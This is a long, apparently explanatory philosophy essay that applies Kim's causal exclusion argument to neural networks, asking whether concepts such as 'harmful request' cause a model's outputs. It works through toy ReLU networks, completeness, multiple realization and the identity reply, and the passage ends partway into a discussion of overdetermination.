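# Causal exclusion arguments against high-level explanations of neural network behavior

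## What is the exclusion argument, and how does it apply to a neural network?

The causal exclusion argument in the philosophy of mind concerns whether thoughts, wishes and other mental states can cause anything. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave it its best-known form. According to the argument, every bodily movement already has a sufficient cause in the brain, so a wish distinct from the brain's activity has nothing left to cause. Kim aimed the argument at nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical states and cause behavior, but are not identical to physical states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* traces the modern form of the central principle to Norman Malcolm in 1968 and credits Kim with developing it most thoroughly.

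The same reasoning could apply to artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. A network's output follows from arithmetic, yet people explain what networks do by concepts and goals. They say that a chatbot refused a request because it took the request to be harmful, or that it praised an essay because it wanted to please. If the arithmetic is enough to produce the refusal, the concept of harm seems to have no causal role, and the explanation looks false.

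### Weights, activations and the word "because"

A neural network is a large mathematical function computed in many small steps. Its basic element, the unit, takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Training sets the weights, which here include the constants, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next.

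A forward pass is one run of this computation from input to output. In a language model, the input is text encoded as numbers, and the output is a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next. A surrounding program uses the scores to pick the next word or piece, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass. A fifty-word refusal therefore takes at least fifty passes.

A low-level explanation of a refusal would list the weights and activations and work through the multiplications. It would not mention harm or the wish to please. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that, in an obvious sense, researchers already have all such facts about any deep learning model. However, people cannot follow an explanation of that size.

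A high-level explanation uses a variable that groups many activation patterns together, such as whether the concept *harmful request* is present or whether the network has a goal. To make such explanations exact, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network implements a high-level computation when that computation is a causal abstraction of the network. Roughly, a change to a variable in the high-level description must correspond to a change inside the network, with matching results. To have beliefs and desires, a language model would need robust dispositions to act as well as internal representations, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024).

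The exclusion argument challenges the claim that a network's concept caused its behavior, even if the network has that concept. Whether chatbots have concepts or desires at all is a separate question. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. For example, a student may want to impress the teacher but ask a question only out of curiosity. Similarly, a model could register a request as harmful but refuse it only because it contains a stock phrase that triggers a refusal wherever it occurs. "It refused because it took the request to be harmful" is a causal claim, so it would be false in this case even though the model did take the request to be harmful.

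The same worry arises when researchers attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to language models. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) notes that such attributions could not explain a model's behavior if the credences were causally inert constructs inferred from its choices.

### Supervenience and multiple realization

High-level properties supervene on low-level ones when the high level cannot differ without some difference at the low level. The encyclopedia's example is a dot-matrix printout of the Mona Lisa. The dots determine the picture, so nobody can change the picture without changing at least one dot. But a printer could shift one dot without turning the portrait into a different one.

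*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) shows that "Y supervenes on X" means the same as "Y is a function of X", so each low-level state comes with exactly one high-level state. For a network, this function maps each activation pattern to either "concept present" or "concept absent". Unlike an ordinary effect, which follows its cause, the high-level state is present as soon as the low-level state is.

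Multiple realization occurs when several low-level states correspond to the same high-level state, so the function from low-level to high-level states has no inverse. Philosophers call the particular low-level state that constitutes a high-level state on one occasion its realizer. Hilary Putnam made multiple realization famous in 1967 as an objection to identifying mental states with brain states. Humans and sharks can both be hungry for fish, with quite different neural activity, so hunger cannot be the neural activity found in humans. The realizer can also change within one person. Someone may have believed since the age of three that a certain cereal tastes good, even though the neurons that constitute the belief have changed.

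The same is plausibly true of neural networks. A request for a poison recipe and a request for help stalking a neighbor will produce different activations in most of a model's units. If the model represents both as harmful, two different activation patterns realize the same high-level state.

In an older debate about neural networks, multiple realization was used to defend high-level explanations. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks at best implement a symbolic program. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that psychologists can then ignore networks if they also assume that details of implementation are irrelevant to higher-level inquiry. According to the exclusion argument, by contrast, the implementation does all the causing, which leaves the concepts with no causal role. Multiple realization still matters to this argument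 because it is the main reason to think that the concept and the activations are two different things.

### Kim's argument

Kim presented the argument with a diagram of four states. M is a mental state, such as Jennie wanting a peach, and P is the brain state that realizes it. M\* is a later mental state, such as Jennie deciding to pick one up, and P\* is the brain state that realizes that decision.

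```
M  . . . . . . >  M*
|                 |
|                 |
P  ------------>  P*
```

The vertical lines stand for supervenience. The solid arrow stands for the causal relation between brain states, which Kim's opponents accept, and the dotted arrow stands for the disputed causal relation.

1. Suppose that M causes M\*: Jennie decides to pick up a peach because she wants one.
2. M\* supervenes on P\*. Once P\* occurs, M\* is bound to occur with it, whatever happened earlier. Kim appealed here to what he called Edwards's dictum, on which a state that something else fully determines at the same moment has no room for a cause at an earlier one.
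3. The only way left for M to bring about M\* is to bring about P\*. To produce the decision, something has to put the brain into the state that realizes it.
4. P\* is a physical event, and every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Let that cause be P.
5. M is distinct from P. The nonreductive physicalist insists on this.
6. P\* already has a sufficient cause, so M is not a further cause of it.
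7. M therefore causes neither P\* nor M\*.

On this account, M still always comes before M\*, but only because P produces P\* and each physical state determines its mental state. Similarly, the position of a moving car's shadow at one moment reliably precedes its position at the next but does not cause it.

According to *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), Kim thought it obvious that what people think and feel makes a difference in the world, and inferred that mental states must be reducible to physical ones. If M helps cause P\*, then M must be identical to P. His argument is directed against the claim that M can have causal power without being identical to P.

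Step 6 depends on the exclusion principle, which Kim restated many times. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2002) collects the versions. In 1989 Kim held that one event cannot have two complete and independent explanations. By 1996 he was writing about causes instead, and allowed each event at most one sufficient cause, except in cases of overdetermination. His 2005 version limits the principle to causes that occur at the same time.

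The principle needs these additions because a flat ban on second causes would be absurd. When a match lights a fuse and the fuse sets off a charge, the lit match and the lit fuse are both sufficient for the explosion in the circumstances. They do not compete, because one works through the other. The principle also exempts overdetermination, where an effect has two causes and each would have been enough without the other. Kim's examples include a man whom two assassins shoot dead at once. This case is exempt because two independent processes cause the death. M and P are not like the assassins, because M depends on P. If someone removed P, there would be no separate M to take its place.

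Beakley also asks what a "complete" cause is. If it is the set of all the factors that contributed to an effect, there can be only one complete cause by definition, and even someone who believes in immaterial souls could accept the principle. To have any force, the principle has to be about sufficient conditions, and then it is a substantial claim about the world that needs support. The encyclopedia adds that the principle could mean either that an event can't have two *sufficient* causes, or that an event with one sufficient cause can't have any other cause, even a partial one. Only the stricter version rules out a wish being a partial cause of an action for which the brain state is sufficient.

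### Four claims that cannot all be true

Weslake's *Exclusion Excluded* (2024) restates the problem as four claims, which makes it easier to see where one can object. The middle column below paraphrases his wording. The right-hand column adapts the claims to networks and should not be attributed to Weslake or to Kim, who wrote about minds and brains.

| Claim | Minds and brains | Neural networks |
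|---|---|---|
| Non-reductionism | Mental properties are distinct from physical properties, though physical properties necessitate them. | The presence of a concept, or the holding of a goal, is distinct from any activation pattern, though the activations necessitate it. |
| Completeness | Every event has a complete causal explanation in terms of physical properties. | Every output has a complete causal explanation in terms of weights and activations. |
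| Mental causation | Some events have causal explanations in terms of mental properties. | Some outputs have causal explanations in terms of concepts or goals. |
| Exclusion | Once one set of properties fully explains an event causally, no other set gives any causal explanation of it. | The same. |

Suppose a concept causally explains one of a network's outputs, as the network version of mental causation allows. By completeness, that output also has a complete causal explanation in weights and activations. By non-reductionism, the concept belongs to a different set of properties. Exclusion then implies that the concept cannot causally explain the output, which contradicts the initial assumption. Anyone who accepts three of the claims must therefore reject the fourth.

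As worded in the table, exclusion would rule out ordinary causal chains, so Weslake exempts causes that lie on the same chain. This exemption does not help nonreductive physicalists. To use it, they would have to claim that the mental state lies on the path between a sufficient physical cause and its effect, and that some other physical state, insufficient for the effect, necessitates the mental state. Weslake thinks no philosopher is willing to hold this position.

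Two things change when the argument is applied to networks instead of brains. First, the lower level is a set of numbers instead of physics. This has precedent. Weslake notes that philosophers have treated biology, neuroscience and even parts of cognitive science as the complete level, which hints that the argument may spread to every level above physics. Second, the support for completeness differs. For brains, the encyclopedia cites the conservation laws of physics and neuroscience's record of finding neural causes of behavior. For a network, people wrote the program that turns activations into outputs, and anyone with a copy can run it, although defining "complete" here takes more care than the table suggests.

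Published comparisons between Kim's problem and computers or networks seem to be few and short. The closest is a page in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, which asks whether the activity in the chips or the video-player program makes a video play on the screen of a fully specified, deterministic computer. It answers that this question has the same structure as the one about minds and brains. *Mental causation in a physical world* (2023) applies Kim's argument to a network, with mathematical functions at the higher level and neurons and synaptic weights at the lower. The paper is about the brain, and it concedes that Kim seems to be right unless the neurons themselves adjust the weights to reduce an error at the higher level.

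In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) asks whether the best explanation of an AI system's actions always cites low-level states of its algorithm or sometimes cites its representations and goals. This question is about which causes to cite, and an exclusionist would reply that only one of the candidates is a cause. None of these works fully examines how Kim's argument applies to artificial networks.

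### A network small enough to check by hand

Real networks are too big for anyone to inspect the premises one by one, so a toy network is useful. It has two hidden units, *a* and *b*, that can each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and a further unit *d* that takes the value 0 or 1. From these the network computes

t = ReLU(a + b − 1) − ReLU(a + b − 2)

y = ReLU(t + d − 1)

and *y* is the output. The weights are the multipliers and constants in these formulas, all of them 1, −1 or −2, and the activations are the values of the units on a given input. Define a concept C that is present when a + b is at least 2 and absent otherwise. Anyone who wants a story can let C stand for "the request is harmful", let y = 1 stand for a refusal, and treat *d* as a switch that has to be on before the network refuses anything. The units *a* and *b* can take nine patterns between them.

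| a | b | a + b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(a + b − 2) | t | C | y if d = 0 | y if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | absent | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | absent | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | absent | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | present | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | present | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | present | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | present | 0 | 1 |
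| **2** | **1** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | present | 0 | **1** |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | present | 0 | 1 |

C supervenes on *a* and *b* because their pattern determines whether C is present. Six of the nine patterns realize C, so it is multiply realized. In all eighteen states of the network (nine patterns, each with *d* off or on), y = 1 exactly when C is present and d = 1.

That last regularity depends on the particular weights. If we delete only the second ReLU term, so that t = ReLU(a + b − 1), then with d = 1 the pattern (1, 1) gives y = 1 while (2, 1) gives y = 2, although C is present in both. The presence of C and the fact that *d* is on no longer determine the output. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* treats whether the high-level state (here, together with *d*) determines the effect as the one empirical question about any higher level. If it does not, the abstraction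 is broken. In the toy network as first defined, the abstraction is intact, so the exclusion argument applies even to a concept that fits the network perfectly.

Suppose the actual state is a = 2, b = 1, d = 1. Then t = 2 − 1 = 1 and y = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Someone asks why the output was 1, and someone else answers, "Because C was present." Here are the four claims about this event.

- C's being present is distinct from the pattern a = 2, b = 1, since C would also have been present under any of five other patterns.
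- The values a = 2, b = 1 and d = 1, with the weights, are sufficient for y = 1. The calculation never mentions C, and a person who knew the three values would learn nothing more about *y* from being told that C was present.
- C's being present caused the output to be 1.
- An effect with a sufficient cause at one level has no distinct cause at another, chains of causes and genuine overdetermination aside.

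The claims about distinctness, sufficiency and exclusion together entail that the presence of C did not cause the output. C would be epiphenomenal, meaning that the activations produce it but it has no effects of its own. The same reasoning applies to every realizer with d = 1, not just (2, 1), so C would never cause any output.

C is a condition on *a* and *b*, so it already holds when those two units have their values, one step before the network computes *t*. C is therefore distinct from *t*, even though *t* equals 1 in exactly the rows where C is present. C stands above (2, 1) as M stands above P in Kim's diagram, and *t* takes the place of P\*. If C were identical to *t*, it would escape exclusion, because *a* and *b* cause *t*, *t* causes *y*, and the exclusion principle exempts causal chains. Whether a researcher who found *t* inside a real network should call it the concept is a fair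 question, but the answer would not protect C from exclusion.

Calling C a partial cause does not help much either. C is not sufficient for y = 1, because y is 0 whenever d is 0, but the pattern a = 2, b = 1 is not sufficient without d = 1 either. Each is sufficient when combined with d = 1, so neither level has an advantage here. In any case, Weslake sees no reason to require more of a mental cause than sufficiency in the circumstances, which is all that most causes in most sciences have.

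### Which claim each reply gives up

The encyclopedia sorts the traditional positions by the claim that each rejects, and the sorting carries over to networks.

The identity reply gives up non-reductionism. On this view, C's being present on this occasion is nothing more than a = 2 and b = 1, so there is only one cause, described in two ways. Kim's own solution for the mind, reduction, is a reply of this kind. Epiphenomenalists keep the distinction between C and the activations but deny that C causes the output. They can accept that the network has the concept and that the concept is a reliable sign of what the network will output, but they must interpret "it refused because it took the request to be harmful" as something other than a causal claim.

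Few people reject completeness outright for software. Interactionist dualists reject it for people because they believe that a nonphysical mind intervenes in the brain, but hardly anyone believes that something intervenes in a forward pass. Weslake lists philosophers who reject it in a subtler way. They accept that the physical facts guarantee the effect but deny that these facts thereby give a complete *causal* explanation of it. Defenders of proportionality, who require a cause to be exactly as specific as its effect calls for, can argue that a = 2, b = 1 is too specific to be the cause of y = 1. Others hold that mental causes have their own kind of effects. For a chatbot, this would make the concept of harm a cause of the refusal as such, and the activations a cause of the exact scores behind its wording.

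Weslake uses the term "compatibilists" for those who reject exclusion. Some of them accept that the output has two causes but see nothing objectionable in this, since the concept and its realizer are not independent in the way that two assassins are. Others start from interventionism, the view that X causes Y if some outside change to X that affects Y only through X would change Y, and they argue that C passes this test as well as *a* and *b* do. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* is also compatibilist, because it finds no reason to dismiss a true functional dependence of behavior on mental states as "excluded". Beakley objects that Kim moves between two exclusion principles, a weak one that his examples support and a much stronger one that his conclusion needs. Weslake also thinks that the best formulation of interventionism makes exclusion false, but he finds that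 this defense exposes a weakness in interventionism itself.

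## Are a network's weights and activations sufficient, and is a concept anything more than activations?

Of the four claims, completeness is that the weights and activations are sufficient for the output, and non-reductionism is that a concept is something other than the activations. If either is false, the exclusion principle gives no reason to deny that the concept causes the output.

### What "complete" has to mean

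Weslake arrives at a precise version of completeness by trying weaker versions and examining what each one allows. The toy network shows why the weaker versions are not enough. In the state a = 2, b = 1, d = 1, its output is 1.

It is far too easy for a cause to count as sufficient if any cause of an effect is sufficient for it, given everything else. By that standard, a = 2 is sufficient for y = 1 because the output would have been 0 with a = 0, even though the output also depended on *b* and *d*.

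In Weslake's next version, a cause is weakly sufficient if, while it is held at its actual value, no change elsewhere could alter the effect, leaving aside changes to the steps between the two. The value a = 2 is not weakly sufficient, because switching *d* off brings the output to 0, and a = 2 together with b = 1 fails for the same reason. The actual values of a, b and *d* together are weakly sufficient.

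Even weak sufficiency allows too much. If a human operator typed the output by hand whenever *d* was off, the actual state, with *d* on, would still guarantee y = 1, but a state with *d* off would not guarantee any particular output. A strongly sufficient cause must guarantee an output for every value it could have taken. The original toy network meets this standard, since each of its eighteen states gives exactly one output.

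The last requirement is strong closure. A description is strongly closed with respect to variables it leaves out if adding them never turns a strongly sufficient cause into an insufficient one. Adding C doesn't do this, because *a* and *b* settle whether C is present. But adding the weights does, because if someone deletes the second ReLU term, the same state gives y = 2. The sufficient cause therefore has to include the weights that operate after *a*, *b* and *d*. For networks, then, completeness is the claim that activations and later weights are together strongly sufficient, in a description that is strongly closed with respect to concepts and goals.

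Weslake allows that learning about a person's mental states would improve his explanations of what the person does, even if he already had all the physical information and the new knowledge didn't help him predict anything more. This qualification answers a complaint about networks. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write down a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, which would be useless for explaining its behavior in a specific context. This would count against completeness if completeness required an explanation, as it does in the four-claim table. Weslake's final version requires only a sufficient cause, which can be useless as an explanation.

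Completeness also does not mean that activations are the *only* causes. E. J. Lowe's *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* compares several principles that physicalists have used, including one on which no physical effect has a non-physical cause. Lowe objects that this principle begs the question, because anyone who adds that some mental events have physical effects can immediately conclude that those mental events are physical. The claim that only weights and activations cause outputs would beg the question about networks in the same way.

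Weslake's version is more modest. He notes that in a description containing both levels, no causal path leads from the mental variables to the effect. But under the interventionist definition he uses, a variable is a cause if it is a cause in at least one accurate description, and a description containing only C, *d* and *y* might be one such description. The exclusion principle is needed to rule that out.

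### One step of a language model

A language model keeps a list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and each layer of the network updates these lists. A set of activations is a complete layer if every route from the input to the output passes through it. Many models add each layer's results to a running total, which carries results from earlier layers past the layer's own units. The units alone are therefore not a complete layer, but the running totals for all tokens are. The totals for the last token alone are not enough, because later layers also use the totals for earlier tokens.

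Let *h* be the activations at one complete layer and W the weights that come after it. The rest of the forward pass computes a score for each of the *n* tokens that might come next, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

s = f(h, W)

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The second formula, called softmax, makes every probability positive and makes them add up to 1.

With exact arithmetic, *h* and W pass all of Weslake's tests. Changing the prompt or an earlier activation while holding *h* fixed leaves the probabilities the same, because the change can affect the output only through *h*. Each value of *h* gives exactly one set of probabilities. A concept present at this layer is a function of *h*, so someone who knows *h* and W learns nothing more about the probabilities from being told that the concept is present.

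The same reasoning applies to every complete layer, and to the prompt together with all the weights. The probabilities therefore have a chain of sufficient causes, which the exclusion principle allows. Lowe uses this point to defend mental causes. A brain state 100 milliseconds before a movement might be sufficient for the movement partly because it produces a mental event 90 milliseconds before the movement, which then helps to produce it. So an earlier sufficient physical cause does not show that everything in between is physical.

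A stricter principle would require a sufficient physical cause at every moment when the movement has any cause. Lowe finds this extravagant for brains, because evidence about the state at 100 milliseconds is not evidence about the state at 90. The stricter principle is true of a forward pass, however, because the layers are finite in number and the activations at each complete layer are sufficient for what follows. There is therefore no gap between two layers where a defender of concepts could put the concept of harm.

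### Chance, rounding and the outside world

This result covers only the probabilities for one token. People usually want to know why a chatbot wrote a particular word or a whole reply, and the weights and activations at one layer are not enough to determine either.

Suppose the toy network turns its output into two scores, 2y for refusing and a constant 1 for complying. In the state a = 2, b = 1, d = 1, where y = 1, softmax gives refusal a probability of e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. If y were 0, the probability would be about 0.27. The surrounding program then draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and refuses if *u* is below the probability. In the original state, the program complies in about 27 draws out of 100, so the activations do not guarantee a refusal.

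There are two ways to restate completeness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a probabilistic version, on which earlier physical events fix the *chance* of every physical event, and says the choice of version makes no substantive difference. In the toy case, the chance of refusal given the activations is 0.73, and adding the presence of C doesn't change it. The other way is to treat *u* as one more low-level variable. A program normally computes its "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number, the seed, so anyone with the seed can work out *u*. Given the activations and u = 0.5, the network is certain to refuse.

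Neither version gives the concept a causal role of its own. With sampling, the activations and *u* together determine the chosen word, and *u* has nothing to do with harm.

Rounding causes a different difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as deterministic functions and experiments on them as perfectly reproducible. That is true of the mathematical function, but a server computes with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each addition rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

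Software that processes many users' requests together may group its additions differently depending on how many requests arrive at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores. Even if the program always picks the highest-scoring token, these differences can change its choice when two tokens are almost tied, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. They rarely matter when one token is far ahead.

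In a description that includes the order of the additions, *h* and W are therefore not quite sufficient for the exact scores. Either we have to add the order to the low-level variables, or completeness holds only up to rounding error. On Weslake's relative notion of closure, a description can be closed with respect to concepts without being closed with respect to everything else, such as the order of the additions or a faulty memory chip that changes a later activation. Rounding does, however, weaken the practical claim that anyone with the prompt and the weights can reproduce a chatbot's output exactly.

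Chance accumulates over a longer reply, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. Suppose a reply has fifty tokens and the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each step. The probability that the program chooses the most likely token every time is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. So the activations in the first forward pass are far from determining the wording of the reply. A sufficient cause of the whole reply would have to include all fifty random numbers used to choose the tokens.

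When a model uses tools, its answer can depend on events outside the network. If a model searches the web halfway through a task, two runs with identical activations up to that point can end with different answers because somebody edited the page in between. The weights and those earlier activations are therefore not sufficient for the final answer. An exclusionist can reply by adding the page's text to the low-level description, since it enters the network as tokens like any other input. But the claim then covers a network, a random number generator and part of the internet, and sufficiency is much harder to prove for that whole system than for one forward pass.

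So completeness is provable for the probabilities at one step, but anything longer requires additional variables. These variables are all low-level, so they give C no new role. The current activations determine C by definition, but whether they also determine a system's *goal* is a separate question.

### Is the concept just the activations?

Under the identity reply, a concept is the same thing as the activations, so asking which of them caused the output is like asking whether water or H₂O put out the fire.

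The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this reply informally in two blog posts. In *Hand vs. Fingers* (2008), he asks whether your hand picks up a cup of water, then describes a mock discovery in which scientists measured the forces that the fingers, thumb and palm exert on the cup, found no force left over, and concluded that the hand exerts none. Nobody would accept this conclusion, since a hand consists of its fingers, thumb and palm.

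*Thou Art Physics* (2008) applies the same idea to free will. Yudkowsky places the person inside physics, so the two don't compete to determine the future. People who picture "Me" and "Physics" as separate causes conclude that if physics determines the future, it leaves no room for them. The posts are about people, but the idea also applies directly to the toy network. Once we have counted what *a* and *b* contribute to the output, C has nothing left to add, as we should expect if C's being present just is a = 2 and b = 1.

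In the comments on *Hand vs. Fingers*, one reader objected that the hand is a special case. The reader argued that "hand" just means the fingers and the rest in their usual arrangement, so the identity is obvious to anyone who understands the word, but that this is not true of consciousness. C is like the hand, because it is defined as a condition on *a* and *b*. A real model's concept of harm is a harder case, because researchers do not start by defining it in terms of activations.

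Yudkowsky answered the reader that knowing *that* the mind is the brain is different from knowing *how*, and that the bare assertion leaves plenty to explain. Likewise, a researcher who knows only that the concept of harm is some pattern of activations does not know which pattern to look for. Finding a pattern from which the researcher can read off harmfulness is not enough either, because the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. A pattern that the network never uses is a poor candidate for the concept that caused the refusal.

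Another commenter compared levels of description to a union in the programming language C, which lets a program read the same location in memory as one large number or as several small ones. It is silly to ask which of these the memory really contains. The comparison shows how two descriptions can have one subject, but it leaves out the fact that concepts discard information. Reading the same bits as one number instead of four can keep all the information, whereas reducing the nine patterns of *a* and *b* to "C present" or "C absent" loses most of it, so nobody can recover (2, 1) from "C present".

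### One event with two properties

This loss of information matters because "C is the activations" can mean two things. It can mean that this occurrence of C on this input is the same event as this occurrence of a = 2, b = 1, or that the *property* of having C present is the same as the property of having a = 2, b = 1.

The claim about the single event is plausible, but it does not settle the dispute. An event has many properties and may have an effect because of only some of them. If a heavy red brick breaks a window, the red brick's impact is the same event as the heavy brick's impact, but the window broke because the brick was heavy. In the toy network, we can ask whether the event produced y = 1 because a was 2 and b was 1, or because C was present. According to the encyclopedia, some nonreductive physicalists, including Davidson, accept that mental events are physical events but hold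 that mental properties are distinct from physical ones. Weslake states all four claims in terms of properties, so they still conflict even if the events are the same.

The claim about properties would remove the conflict, but it is false as it stands. If two properties are the same, nothing can have one without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of having a mass of one kilogram and having a mass of 2.2 pounds. C and (2, 1) fail this test because C has five other realizers and so can occur without (2, 1).

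A better candidate is a direction. Researchers often say that a concept is a direction in a network's activations, meaning a fixed set of proportions in which the activations vary together. In the toy network the direction is (1, 1), and the sum a + b measures how far a pattern lies along it. If a concept is literally a direction, it cannot be the cause of any particular output, because the direction depends on the weights and is the same for every input, whether the network refuses or not. How far the current pattern lies along the direction does vary, so "the concept is present" should mean that the pattern lies far enough along it. For C, this means a + b ≥ 2.

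This property is present in exactly the same cases as C. It is also a property of the activations, because the network computes a + b on its way to *t*. Whether it is a low-level property depends on the low-level vocabulary. If that vocabulary includes every condition that can be stated in terms of activations, C belongs to it, non-reductionism is false of C, and the identity reply succeeds. If it includes only the exact values of individual units, a + b ≥ 2 is already a high-level property and the argument goes through. The network itself does not determine which vocabulary to use. The exclusionist would have to explain why exact values are the real causes and a condition on those values is not, which is close to what the exclusion argument is supposed to prove.

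### The same concept in different activations

A direction that works for one network need not work for another. If *a* is a ReLU unit, we can multiply all its incoming weights, including the constant, by 3 and divide its weight in later formulas by 3. Since ReLU(3x) = 3 × ReLU(x), the unit's value triples, but the division cancels this and the network gives the same output on every input. The pattern (2, 1) has become (6, 1), and the direction is now (1/3, 1). The old test no longer works, because the pattern (3, 0) in the new network has a sum of 3 but corresponds to (1, 0) in the old network, where C is absent.

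Reordering the units has a similar effect. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and if their weights move with them, all of these networks compute the same function. Training usually starts from random weights, so two models that learned the same distinction need not have the same order or scale of units. The claim that "the concept of harm is *this* direction" can therefore be true of at most one model, or of models that share their weights.

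Someone who thinks concepts are identical to activations can call these differences superficial, like the difference between feet and meters, because a simple conversion takes us from one network to the other. This objection is fair. The symmetries prove that no list of activation values identifies a concept across models, but not that models carry out the same task in deeply different ways.

More serious differences can occur within one model. A harmful request in English and its French translation start as different tokens, so their activations differ at first. The concept of harm is one region of the activations at a later layer if the two requests come to share a direction there, and at least two regions if the model handles them separately all the way to the output. A concept can also take different forms at different depths. If a researcher finds C in the pair (2, 1) and calls *t* =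 1 the same concept one step later, two numbers realize it at one layer and a single number at the next.

These cases have to be settled by experiments on each model. If a test that detects harmfulness from a model's activations on English text also works on French text, that would suggest a shared pattern, though Millière and Buckner's pond example gives a reason to check whether the model uses that pattern.

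*Questioning the Causal Inheritance Principle* (2010) reports the view that multiple realization is probably the norm between individual people. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, could also change a concept's realizer within one network, because it changes both the weights that produce the activations and the weights that use them.

### Kim's way out and what it costs

Kim thought that multiple realization is compatible with reduction. His method, functional reduction, first defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) gives the standard example of pain, defined as the internal state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes groans and winces. The next step is to find the physical state that plays this role in a given kind of creature and explain how it does so. For a language model,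 the concept of harm would be the internal state that requests for poison or for help with stalking typically produce and that typically leads to a refusal. Researchers would then look for the activations that play this role in a particular model and trace how the later weights turn them into a refusal.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, adds the Causal Inheritance Principle, according to which an instance of a mental property has exactly the causal powers of the state that realizes it on that occasion. He argues that denying this means accepting causal powers that magically emerge at the higher level. In the toy network, C's presence in the actual state has the powers of a = 2, b = 1, so if the pattern helps to cause the output, C does too. The pattern's powers don't exclude C's, because they are the same powers.

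The cost comes from another of Kim's principles, which says that science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers. If different realizers have different powers, they belong to different kinds, and a mental kind splits into as many kinds as it has realizers. Applied to the toy network, this principle gives an answer that depends on which effects we count:

| Realizers of C | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(a + b − 2) | t |
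|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2), (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The six realizers fall into three kinds if we look at the two ReLU terms, but they form a single kind if we look only at *t* and the output. Without the second ReLU term, the differences between the realizers reach the output, and C splits. Kim's principle therefore breaks up a multiply realized concept only when its realizers differ in the effects that concern us.

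The split limits what we can generalize from one model to another, as Kim's example of jade shows. "Jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every jade sample we have tested is green jadeite, we have learned nothing about the color of nephrite. Similarly, suppose researchers establish in one model that the concept of harm leads to refusal even when the request is in verse. On Kim's view, they should not assume the same of a second model that realizes the concept differently. Kim concludes that there can be no unified science of pain, only theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on. For networks, this would mean a separate theory of the concept of harm for each family of models.

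The encyclopedia reports the reply to Kim that realizers of pain must share some effects, or they would not count as realizers of pain. The same is true of the concept of harm, since by definition its realizers typically lead to refusal. This gives a researcher some reason to expect models to agree, but only on the effects in the definition. The definition does not settle, for example, whether the concept still works on requests written in verse.

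Critics also asked Kim what the pains of dogs and people have in common if pain is one physical property in dogs and another in people. Pober (2022) calls this the generality problem and defends a version of reduction that aims to solve it. Some critics thought Kim's view amounted to denying that pain in general exists. Kim answered that all pains share their causal role, and that functionalists can offer nothing more, since they define pain by that role.

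The answer leaves open what "the concept of harm" refers to. If it refers to whatever state plays the role in a given model, the concept can cause a refusal, but it is a different property in each model with a different realizer. "It refused because it took the request to be harmful" would then refer to different causes in chatbots with different realizers. If it refers to the shared role, meaning the property of having *some* state that plays it, the concept is the same in every model, but it is distinct from the activations in any one of them, so the exclusion argument applies to it again. Kim argues that having one of the states P₁, P₂ and so on is the same property as being in P₁ or P₂ or the rest, and he doubts that such a mixed collection has causal powers of its own.

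## If both the concept and the activations cause the output, is the output caused twice over?

Someone who thinks concepts cause outputs can accept that the concept of harm is distinct from the activations and say that both caused the refusal. Kim worries that the refusal would then have two sufficient causes at the same moment, just as a death would if two members of a firing squad hit the victim together.

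### What is wrong with two sufficient causes

The worry rests on two claims that Bennett (2007) states separately in *Exclusion Again*. The first is that an effect with more than one sufficient cause is overdetermined, and the second is that the effects of mental causes are not systematically overdetermined. Together they imply that mental causes cannot regularly produce effects that also have sufficient physical causes.

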